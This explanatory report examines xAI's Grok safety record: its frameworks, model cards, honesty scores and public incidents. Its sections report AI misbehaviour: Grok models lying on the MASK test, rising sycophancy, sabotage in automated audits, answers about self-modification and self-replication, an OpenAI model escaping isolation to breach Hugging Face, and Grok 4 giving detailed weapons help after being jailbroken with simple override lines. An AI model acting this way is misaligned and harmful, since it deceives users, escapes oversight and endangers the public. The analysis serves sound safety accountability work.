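# xAI's safety record and the weakest-link problem among AI developers

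## xAI, the voluntary safety commitments and the question they raise

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. It makes Grok, a family of AI models and the chatbot that runs on them. It is one of the frontier developers, the handful of companies whose best models are at or near the highest capability available anywhere. xAI has signed the same voluntary safety commitments as its rivals, public promises that no law obliged any of them to make, and it has often fallen short of them.

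How much that matters depends on a claim about the industry as a whole. If one developer with little restraint can undo the care that all the others take, then xAI's record is everybody's problem. If it can't, the record is mostly a problem for xAI and for the people who use or run into Grok. ("Restraint" covers any safety measure that costs a developer speed, capability or sales, such as testing before release, refusing requests or delaying a model.)

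### The company and its names

Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with eleven researchers. That same month, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that Musk signed. It called on all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter said the pause should be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly.

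Starting a company did not strictly break the letter's terms. xAI had no model yet, and the signatories wrote that they were not asking for a pause on AI development in general. But Musk does not seem to have expected much to come of the letter. *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) quotes him as saying at a conference in France that June, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause". He said he had wanted to put the view on record. xAI released the first Grok in November.

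xAI began as a public-benefit corporation, a legal form in which a company states a public purpose and its directors weigh that purpose alongside profit. By May 2024 it had given up that status. In March 2025 it took over X, the social network formerly known as Twitter, where Grok answers users in public posts. Then, in February 2026, Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI. Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, called the deal unconventional; xAI accounted for about $250 billion of the total. By the end of March all eleven of the researchers who had started the company with Musk had left.

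The company's name has changed twice since. Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported the first change in July 2026. In October, after President Donald Trump called for replacing the term "AI" with "super intelligence", Musk said that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, according to Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on 27 October, give its legal name as SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC. Below, "xAI" means the company under all of these names.

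### What the companies promised at Seoul

In May 2024 the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea held a summit on AI in Seoul. On its opening day they announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

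The full text, which survives in an archive copy as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered promises. The only promise with a deadline comes before them, in the opening paragraph: each company would publish a safety framework, focused on severe risks, by the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. (xAI had only a draft by then, and later missed its own date for the finished version.)

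The companies did not say what counts as severe. Ministers who met on the summit's last day gave some examples in a separate statement: AI that helps malicious people acquire chemical or biological weapons, and AI that can evade human oversight. The law firm Freshfields repeats these examples in its briefing, *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

A framework works mainly through thresholds, which are measured levels of capability or behaviour at which it requires safeguards or forbids release. The companies agreed to state the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and to explain how they chose it. It also had to be possible to check whether a model had crossed that point.

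Suppose a developer draws its line at a model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. It tests each new model for that ability before release, and perhaps during training. If a model comes too close, the developer adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse or filtering its answers. It then judges how much risk remains and goes ahead only if that risk is below the line. If no safeguard could reduce the risk that far, the signatories committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". On paper this is a strong promise, since it covers developing the model as well as deploying it.

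A system card, also called a model card, is the report a developer releases with a model, describing how it tested the model and what risks it found. It should include what the developer found when it applied its policy to that model. The Seoul text does not use the term. The closest it comes is a general promise to report publicly on models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. The omission matters because, without system cards, outsiders can read a company's rules but have little way of telling whether the company followed them.

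The commitments gave companies considerable discretion. Each company chose its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". It could revise its approach later if it publicly explained why, and it could withhold sensitive commercial information if the harm from disclosure outweighed the benefit to society. The definition of "frontier AI" covered only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company some way behind the leaders could argue that the commitments did not apply to its models.

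The companies called the commitments voluntary, and there was no enforcement mechanism. The text contains no penalty and gives nobody the job of deciding whether a signatory has kept its word. Supporters of the agreement acknowledged this. In the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wrote that the commitments would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, described them as helping to lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

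There was already some reason to doubt that developers would keep voluntary commitments. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four leading developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a Politico report of April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the British government's testers that access. When the magazine asked the government when it would push for mandatory commitments, it replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". In May 2024, a signatory that did nothing risked little more than embarrassment, though some jurisdictions have since made publishing a framework a legal duty.

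Developers still make voluntary safety commitments. On 29 September 2026 xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact. Musk signed for xAI. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that, under the pact, a developer should have internal controls that track dangerous capabilities, a dedicated team to run them, an external auditor to check that they work and an independent board committee to oversee the team. Trump called the pact "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as formalising self-regulation. The pact leaves room for later laws, though, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only a start.

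### Four claims inside one

The usual worry about a company like xAI is that an industry is only as safe as its least careful member. This conflates at least four claims.

1. The least careful developer sets the level of risk for everyone.
2. Its existence leads rivals to loosen their own rules.
3. It takes customers from suppliers that set limits.
4. It makes agreements to slow down useless or impossible.

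Any one of these four claims can be true while the rest are false, and they need different evidence. Misconduct at xAI, however bad, does not establish any of them, because it shows that xAI is careless but not that the carelessness has effects beyond the company's own products. All four also assume that xAI is the least careful developer that matters, which is not obvious. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, was not among the sixteen companies at Seoul.

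Whether the least careful AI developer determines the overall risk depends on the type of harm. Economists call a shared benefit a weakest-link good when its level depends on whoever contributes least, as a sea wall's protection depends on its lowest stretch. Some AI dangers work this way. If nine chatbots refuse to help make a nerve agent and a tenth agrees, a would-be poisoner can use the tenth, and the nine refusals prevent little harm, provided the tenth is capable enough to help. Many other harms add up across companies. When chatbots give bad medical advice, each developer's care protects its own users, so the total damage is closer to the sum of the harm from each company.

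The claim would be supported by cases in which other models refused to help someone who then did the damage with the permissive model. Tests showing that the permissive model can do what the others refuse to do would also support it. Serious harm that starts at the more careful companies would count against it, and there has been some. Deutscher notes OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models was behind a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The model had bypassed a mechanism that should have isolated it from the web. Higher standards at xAI would not have prevented the breach.

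If rivals loosen their rules, the extra danger comes from their models rather than from Grok. This risk is separate from the risk that xAI itself causes a disaster, and either could happen without the other. Some safety frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival has released a comparable model without them. A company can also shorten its testing without disclosing it.

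It is hard to show that xAI caused another company to relax a safety rule, because companies have their own reasons to relax rules and can conveniently blame a reckless competitor in public. Good evidence would be a change that came soon after an xAI release and that people inside the company attributed to xAI. A competitor clause that nobody has invoked is much weaker evidence. If a company relaxed a rule because it was worried about OpenAI or Google, that is evidence about competition in general, but not much about the effect of the least careful competitor. If companies kept or tightened their rules while xAI was at its most lax, that would count against the claim.

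Losing customers to xAI is one way a rival could come under pressure to weaken its safety rules. But a supplier can lose a contract over a refusal and keep the rule, or drop the rule out of fear before any customer has left. A buyer who moved work to xAI because another supplier would not allow it would be evidence that safety rules drive customers away. Growth in xAI's sales would not be enough, since people may choose Grok for its price or because they already use X. Careful companies could also gain customers, since some buyers will avoid a supplier whose chatbot might embarrass them.

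This argument dates back to the pause letter. Mollman reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the AI researcher who left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology, thought the proposed pause made no sense because the research would continue in China. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called it "sort of a collective action problem", meaning that each company has reason to continue unless they all stop.

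The complaint that a coordinated slowdown would be useless is separate from the complaint that it would be impossible. In a coordinated slowdown, several developers reduce the pace of frontier development together, under terms each can verify. It is useless if a holdout, a developer that stays outside, reaches the same dangerous point when it would have anyway and the others' restraint does nothing to soften the result. How far behind the holdout is therefore matters a great deal. If it is a year behind, the others may be able to slow down for months before it catches up. The slowdown is impossible if the others refuse to begin without the holdout. The companies' stated conditions are some evidence of what they would accept, though a company that does not want to slow down may set a condition that it expects nobody to meet. An agreement that left out a serious competitor and still held would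 count against both complaints. A government that could compel the holdout would remove much of the difficulty, even if the claim about risk were entirely right.

xAI is an awkward test case for this last claim, because it is not a holdout in the plain sense. It signed at Seoul and it signed again at the White House. A company that signs and then does little may damage an agreement more than one that openly refuses, since the other parties cannot tell from the list of signatures who is actually holding back. Or it may do less damage, because the signature gives critics a standard to hold it to. Much depends on what xAI did with the promises once it had made them.

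## xAI's safety framework and model documentation, 2025–2026

xAI published its first safety framework on 10 February 2025, the day the summit in France opened, and so just inside the Seoul deadline. It was a draft. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) runs to eight pages and covers only "future models not currently in development". xAI promised an updated version within three months.

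Read literally, that limit on scope excluded even Grok 4, which was already in development when the draft appeared. A notice attached to the December 2025 version of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* gives approximate dates for when the company began training each of its models, and Grok 4's is about September 2024. The only model on the list with a later start than the draft is Grok 4.1, which xAI began training in about May 2025 and released in November.

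For each test, xAI's draft gave a placeholder threshold of "X%" with an example beside it. The example was 15% for the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to troubleshoot practical laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and the best language model of January 2025 scored 35.4%. Taken at face value, 15% was a strict standard, since Grok, apparently with its safeguards on, would have had to score lower than the experts. The draft also said that safeguards would be adequate "only if" the model's results stayed within the thresholds, a sentence that does not appear in the finished version.

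xAI released a draft framework on 10 February 2025 and promised to finish it within three months, but missed the 10 May deadline. It released the draft again on 20 February with the same promise, and missed the later deadline of 20 May too. It published the finished framework on 20 August. Accounts of the delay differ because they start from different deadlines. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written by Gallagher for the Midas Project, a group that tracks companies' safety policies, counts six months from the Seoul deadline in February. Counting from 10 May gives 102 days. The longer count treats the February draft as no framework at all, which seems only partly fair to me because xAI did publish something on time, though it lacked the thresholds that the Seoul commitments called for.

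### Grok 4 without a system card

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, between the missed date and the finished framework. It published no system card with the model. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, called such a report an industry standard, though OpenAI and Google had been late with some of theirs or skipped them.

Researchers at rival companies criticised the omission, and some people took it to mean that xAI had not tested for dangerous capabilities. Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser, replied on X that this was false and that xAI had run such evaluations on Grok 4, but he did not give the results. xAI published them on 20 August, six weeks after the launch, in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). This was the company's first card for any model, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical essay published soon afterwards.

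The delay mattered because Grok 4 outscored human experts on two biology tests. On the text-only part of the virology test, it scored 60% through the API (the interface developers use to build on a model) and 71% in the consumer version, roughly three times the expert average. On BioLP-bench, where a model has to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol, it scored 47% and 44% respectively, against 38.4% for experts. xAI named biology as its area of highest concern. It had added filters that block detailed help with biological and chemical weapons, and judged the overall risk low with these safeguards. In hacking, outside testers found Grok 4 weaker than a human professional at carrying out a complete attack, so xAI relied on the model's ordinary refusals.

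The card supports Hendrycks's claim that testing took place, but it does not establish when. xAI wrote in the cards for its next two models that it had run the evaluations before release. The Grok 4 card has no such statement, and xAI describes the versions it tested as those "now available" to customers. According to the essay, xAI apparently added its instructions against misuse to the system prompt, the text a model receives before every conversation, only in late August. If so, the near-perfect refusal rates in the card are for a version with more safeguards than the one people were using in July.

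### The August framework and its two limits

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), the finished version, applied to xAI's models generally and replaced the placeholders with two numbers.

The first concerns weapons. xAI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built a set of biology and chemistry questions, some harmless and some restricted. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions to be fit for deployment. xAI also listed the steps towards a weapon that it would block help with, such as getting round controls on laboratory supplies, acquiring a listed pathogen or altering one. Filters screen conversations for these topics and return a short refusal.

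The other limit concerns loss of control, when people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. A model met this limit if it lied in fewer than half of its answers on a test called MASK.

In August, xAI dropped all the other thresholds the draft had tentatively planned. The virology test stayed on its list of benchmarks, but no score would require xAI to act. By then Grok 4 had scored four times the draft's example figure, although xAI measured this with safeguards removed, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable. In February xAI wrote that it "would immediately notify" law enforcement if it learned of an imminent catastrophe, but the August version says only that it "may" do so if it determines that this is warranted.

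xAI kept one provision from the draft that bears on all the rest. It is "conceivable", the company wrote, that for some releases the expected benefits may outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identifies. Its example was a model with dangerous hacking skills that might help defenders more than attackers. A provision like this is sensible enough in itself. It also means that a model over the limit need not be held back, and xAI named nobody who would make that decision and no procedure for making it.

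### The limit on lying

*A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems* describes MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge), which Hendrycks helped create. The benchmark tests whether a model will knowingly contradict its own beliefs under pressure. A model can be wrong about the world and still pass if it states what it believes.

In the test, the tester puts the model in a situation where lying would be useful and records its answer. In a separate conversation, without the pressure, the tester asks about the same fact to find out what the model believes, then compares the two answers. Suppose a model plays a press officer whose employer wants to deny a product recall. If it denies the recall under pressure but consistently acknowledges it when simply asked, that counts as a lie.

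xAI used a set of 1,000 such questions and calculated

P(lie) = (questions on which the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it) ÷ (all questions).

The honesty score is 1 − P(lie). The denominator includes questions the model dodges and questions on which it has no settled belief. An honesty score of 57% therefore means that in 57% of cases the tester did not catch the model in an outright lie, not that the model told the truth 57% of the time.

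Grok 4 lied on 43% of the questions and passed, because the limit was a rate below 50%. Six days after publishing the framework, xAI reported a rate of 71.9% for its new coding model in the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), but released the model anyway. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's xAI releases agentic coding model aimed at high speed* (2025) dates the release to 28 August, eight days after the date on the framework.

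xAI did not hide the figure. It suggested that its safety training might be part of the cause, because that training teaches the model to answer anything that does not show clear intent to do something prohibited. It then argued that the result posed no serious concern, since Grok Code Fast 1 was meant for coding agents (programs in which a model edits files and runs commands by itself) and xAI did not expect many people to use it as a general assistant.

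This argument has some merit, because MASK questions deal with press statements, misreported statistics, requests for disinformation and similar situations that a coding agent will rarely encounter. A programmer needs to know whether the agent lies about its own work, for instance by reporting a fix it never made. xAI had not measured that in 2025, since it ran MASK in ordinary chat without coding tools.

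But *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* replies that the rule contains no such exception. The rule requires a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 for deployment, "full stop, not conditional on capabilities or use case". Gallagher adds that loss of control is arguably a greater danger with agents than with chatbots, because agents take actions. xAI's own model card also weakens the case for an exemption. In it, the company explained that it ran most of the Grok 4 evaluations on Grok Code Fast 1 because customers could use the model for general-purpose chat through the API.

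I think the reply is right about the rule, although the provision about benefits outweighing risks would have let xAI release the model without breaking the framework as a whole. xAI did not invoke that provision and instead argued that the test did not matter for this product, which amounts to writing an exception after seeing the result.

The same essay argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, the possibility that an AI system pursues harmful aims of its own. On that view, a model scoring 40% would be hardly more reassuring than one scoring 72%, and the breach is evidence of how much weight xAI gave its own rules, not of an approaching disaster.

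### A second breach, and a misread number

xAI released Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper general-purpose model, on 19 September 2025. It can reason at length before answering or skip the reasoning to save time. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports dishonest answers on 47% of MASK questions with reasoning and 63% without.

The coding exemption could not apply here, and xAI offered no other. It called the increase "noticeable" and advised developers who care about truthfulness to leave reasoning on. It also tried adding an instruction to be truthful, which cut the rates to 21% and 54%. Without reasoning, then, the model stayed over the limit even with the remedy. And xAI had not applied the remedy: it reported that the deployed system prompt did not include explicit instructions to avoid deception. A month earlier, in the framework, it had described just such an instruction as one of its safeguards.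 (The card is inconsistent on this point. An earlier passage has xAI implementing the instruction in Grok 4 Fast.)

Grok 4.1 and its model card followed on 17 November. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives MASK results of 0.49 for the reasoning version and 0.46 for the one that answers directly. Gallagher describes the first figure as an honesty rate of 49%, but xAI's results table shows that it is a dishonesty rate, as The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* correctly reports. Grok 4.1 passed with that rate, whereas a model that was honest 49% of the time would, on xAI's formula, lie 51% of the time and fail.

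Grok 4.1 scored 49% on MASK, passing by about one percentage point. Treating the test's 1,000 questions as a random sample of the situations it covers gives a standard error of √(0.49 × 0.51 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points, so the model could easily have failed on a fresh set of questions. The result was also worse than Grok 4's, even though xAI wrote that training for honesty had reduced the model's lying. Sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user's mistaken suggestion, rose from 7% to 19% with reasoning and 23% without.

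xAI disclosed an error of its own in the same card. Its earlier refusal tests were supposed to cover six languages, but a faulty setting meant that only the English questions had run. For the previous models xAI had reported that they answered 0% of harmful requests. With all six languages included, Grok 4.1 answered 7% with reasoning and 5% without.

The Grok 4.1 card also allows a partial check on the other limit, 1 in 20. As the critical essay noted, xAI had not said in August whether Grok 4 met it. For Grok 4.1, xAI reported that the input filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions and 0% of restricted chemistry questions when they were asked directly. When the questions came with a prompt injection, text designed to fool the filter, it missed 20% and 12%. The model may still refuse a question that gets past the filter, so these are not answer rates and don't establish a breach.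 But xAI never specified whether its limit covered disguised questions, which someone seriously seeking a pathogen would presumably use.

### California's law and Grok 4.20

xAI wrote its December 2025 framework to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a framework. xAI adopted the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The August version had focused on events that caused more than 100 deaths or the same amount of damage. xAI also added reviews of test results before deployment, regular audits of whether staff were following the framework, and a check for catastrophic risks before a model is widely used inside the company.

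Both numerical limits were unchanged three months after a general-purpose model had exceeded one of them. The provision about benefits and a sentence promising further thresholds were also unchanged.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from 7 April, covers a model that was by then already available in the consumer apps. It is a more searching document than those before it. xAI had outside evaluators examine an early version for deceptive behaviour, though it neither named them nor published what they found. It also ran an automated audit, in which one AI system builds detailed scenarios that push another towards misconduct. In the scenarios that tested for sabotage against xAI itself, Grok 4.20 misbehaved 4% of the time, down from 12% for Grok 4. xAI even reported that when testers asked what the model would do without any duties or constraints, its answers included modifying itself and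 spreading copies of itself. A company bent on concealment would have left that out.

The table compares the card's main results with the earlier ones. AgentHarm measures how often a model carries out malicious multi-step tasks, such as fraud. AgentDojo measures how often a model follows hostile instructions planted in the material it is working with. Lower scores are better in every column.

| Model | Date of card | Lying on MASK | AgentHarm | AgentDojo |
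|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (API) | 20 Aug 2025 | 43% | 14% | 2% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 Aug 2025 | 71.9% | 17% | 26.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | 19 Sep 2025 | 47% | 8% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast, no reasoning | 19 Sep 2025 | 63% | 10% | 3% |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning | 17 Nov 2025 | 49% | 14% | 5% |
| Grok 4.1, no reasoning | 17 Nov 2025 | 46% | 4% | 1% |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 7 Apr 2026 | 27% (modified test) | 30% | 33% |

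Grok 4.20 did far better on lying than any predecessor, but xAI used a modified version of MASK and did not describe the modification. It compared the new score with 43% for Grok 4, the same figure it had published from the original test, so the two scores may not be comparable. Grok 4.20 did much worse than Grok 4.1 on the other two measures. It carried out nearly a third of the malicious tasks, and a third of the hijacking attempts worked. xAI had no limit for either measure. The company wrote that the model refused most of the malicious requests and that it would look into further safeguards. It judged that Grok 4.20 posed no significantly greater risk than earlier generations.

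### The limits disappear

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June. It follows the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and sorts the dangers into the code's four groups: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

Parts of the new framework are firmer than anything xAI had written before. The company commits to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, and it requires evaluation before public release. It has removed the provision that let benefits outweigh a bad result. It has also dropped the previous year's claim that its models remained less capable than a human professional at cyberattacks, and now accepts that frontier models can give attackers meaningful help.

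The newest framework also drops the numerical limits on lying and on answering restricted questions, and it does not mention MASK. xAI refers to risk tiers and to thresholds that a model might reach but does not specify them, though it may well do so in an internal document. In August 2025, a reader could compare a number in a system card with one in the framework and see that the model had failed. Outsiders can no longer do this. The newest framework falls further short of the Seoul promise of checkable thresholds than the two before it.

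SpaceXAI's next card, the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (14 July 2026), describes the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry as "solid but sub-threshold". Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on the virology test, but neither the card nor the framework gives a threshold to compare that score with. The card came out after the model had launched. In *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, Peers covered the launch and described the model as a joint product with Cursor, which makes coding software.

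xAI's best case for its safeguards rests on the results in this card. Under a large and regularly updated set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, Grok 4.5 complied with 0.73% of the requests it should have refused. Without them it complied with 1.1% of a broad range of prohibited requests and with none for sexual images of children. It correctly handled about 97% of the questions in the tests on weapons of mass destruction. xAI also reported on the kind of honesty that matters in a coding agent. In an internal test of whether a model claims work it has not done, Grok 4.5 scored 84%, where a higher score means fewer false claims. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 65% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 59%. These are the company's own measurements, several of them on tests that no outsider can run. They are still the right kind of evidence, and xAI had published much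 less of it a year earlier.

The same card shows why the safeguards need to hold. With its restrictions off, Grok 4.5 succeeded on 80.4% of tasks in CyberGym, a benchmark that has a model reproduce crashes and build working attacks from known software flaws. GPT-5.5 managed 73.7%. (Opus 4.8 refused the tasks and so scored zero.)

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* was published on 12 August 2026. Its stated main purpose is to describe what the model can do and where it is most useful. About 20 of its 40 pages cover performance in coding, office work, engineering and search, and about a dozen cover safety. The honesty test is now a variant called MASK-Rectified. Five days after publication, xAI issued a revised card with corrected results for four evaluations, including MASK and the test on self-harm. xAI disclosed the mistake itself, as it had with the language error of 2025. But the wrong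 figures had been public for five days, and no outside body had checked them before release.

xAI has continued to bring out models at a quick pace. The catalogue in Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models* lists Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.7 alongside 4.6 and 4.20, and describes Grok 4.7 as a model for coding and office work that spends longer on hard tasks and checks its own results.

### The Future of Life Institute's grade

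The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, grades AI companies twice a year. In July 2026, its *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave xAI an F and ranked it seventh of nine companies, ahead of DeepSeek and Mistral, which also failed. In the previous edition, xAI had received a D and ranked fourth.

To produce the grades, the institute gathers public documents and companies' survey answers and sorts the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then grade each company in each area against an absolute standard, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential. The panel included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford.

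xAI received a D for its safety framework, a D for sharing information and a D− for assessing risks. It failed on current harms, on governance and on preparing for existential risk, meaning risk to the survival of humanity. The panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. It also found that no procedure connects a breached threshold to a decision about deployment, which makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding". The MASK episode is a fair illustration.

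When xAI fell to seventh, it lost to Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, the two Chinese companies directly above it, mainly on current harms, where they got a C− and xAI an F. Its documentation does not explain the fall, because xAI got higher grades than both companies on safety frameworks and risk assessment, and neither of them has published a framework. The current harms area covers the offensive and sexualised material Grok produced in public, and for this edition the institute added two indicators to it, on major incidents and military use. Some of xAI's drop may therefore come from a change in what the panel was grading. The margins were also small. xAI scored 0.65 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87 on a scale where an A is 4.

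xAI did not return the survey, which five of the nine companies completed. "No evidence" of a safety team is thus partly a finding about the company's silence. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the panel graded the December framework, which still had its two limits, and could not take account of the version that removed them.

The panel also could not see the newer model cards, which address one of its complaints. It had faulted xAI for publishing nothing on whether its models can carry out AI research, an ability that many safety researchers consider dangerous because it could speed up the development of still stronger systems. The Grok 4.5 card has a section on this ability, with 29 tasks taken from the work of xAI's own engineers. xAI presents a high score on these tasks as a benefit to customers and does not say what score would be a reason for caution.

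## Grok's public failures and what they cost xAI

xAI's F for current harms was due more to Grok's behaviour than to the company's paperwork. Much of that behaviour took place publicly on X.

### The prompt changes of May and July 2025

On 14 May 2025 Grok started telling people on X about "white genocide" in South Africa, the claim that white people there are victims of an organised campaign of killing. Many of these people had asked about something else. Space Daily describes a user who asked how many times HBO had changed its name and got a short answer followed by a rant. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes another who wanted to check a baseball player's salary. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'*, put the number at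 "dozens of posts", which is best read as a minimum.

xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. It then said that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever did this had got round the company's review process for prompt changes, xAI said in the statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). xAI promised new checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and it posted the prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code. It did not say what had happened to the people responsible, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted. Nor was the explanation new. xAI had blamed an unauthorised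 change for an incident in February too, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), so whatever it fixed after the first one had not closed the gap.

The July episode was uglier. On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Four days later Grok was praising Adolf Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". The best-known exchange, PolitiFact recounts, began with a troll account named Cindy Steinberg that had insulted children killed in the Texas floods. Grok treated the account's Jewish surname as the explanation for the insults. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler. Users solicited some of what followed. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second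 Holocaust, and that other users got it to write violent rape narratives.

xAI deleted posts and for a time restricted Grok to answering with images, according to PinkNews' *Musk's AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts* (2025). The faulty update had been active for 16 hours, xAI said in the apology reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). There is no good count of the posts. CBS News wrote only that the Grok team had deleted "several".

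xAI's account of the cause runs as follows. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July it changed some code that feeds the bot on X, and the change brought back a set of retired instructions, according to the statement in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic racist posts* (2025). These left Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", extremist ones included, as quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The bot reads posts before it replies to them, so under the old instructions it took on the views of whatever it was reading. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

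Musk gave a different explanation on the same day. He wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025). The difference matters because a company can correct a bad prompt in minutes but has to retrain a bad foundation model, the language model underlying the chatbot. Both explanations may be right. In *Grok 4* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison relays Ian Bicking's observation that changing the system prompt does not push other companies' models into Nazism. If the prompt triggered Grok's behavior, something in its training had made it susceptible.

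Willison also noticed that the instructions xAI blamed in July were missing from the prompts it had published on GitHub. This undercuts xAI's main remedy from May, which was to publish the prompts, because outsiders still couldn't see all of the instructions Grok was given.

### A stranger's test of Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the MechaHitler posts and, as the previous section described, without a system card. Over the next two days an anonymous forum user tried it out and published the results as *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025). The tester asked for help with chemical weapons, a dangerous pathogen, an illegal drug, terrorist propaganda and suicide. The tester used no elaborate tricks. Some requests came with a line telling Grok to "ignore extraneous instructions" or a remark that they were "for educational purposes", and the one about suicide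 was worded indirectly. Grok answered them in detail. Summaries of its reasoning showed that it had often recognised a request as dangerous or illegal and gone ahead anyway.

The tester was one person who tried a handful of prompts, did not give them to any rival model, and did not establish that any of the instructions would work. Still, a few detailed answers on the most obviously forbidden subjects are enough to show that nothing was reliably blocking them. CyberScoop's *Why skipping security prompting on Grok's newest model is a huge mistake* reports that an AI security testing company judged Grok 4 "not suitable for enterprises" unless the customer added substantial security instructions.

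By 15 July the tester had found some crude keyword filters for chemistry, biology and self-harm, but they stopped none of the methods in the post. This is another sign that xAI's August model card describes a better-protected product than the one it had launched. In that card, xAI listed child sexual abuse material among the requests it most wanted Grok 4 to refuse.

### Sexualised images of real people

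In December 2025 xAI gave all users tools for generating and editing images with Grok. By January people were using them to make realistic fake sexual images of real people, mostly women, and researchers warned that some appeared to show children. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports this chronology, part of it from a lawsuit by the state of Virginia. On X, a user only had to reply to a stranger's photograph, tag Grok and ask it to change the person's clothes.

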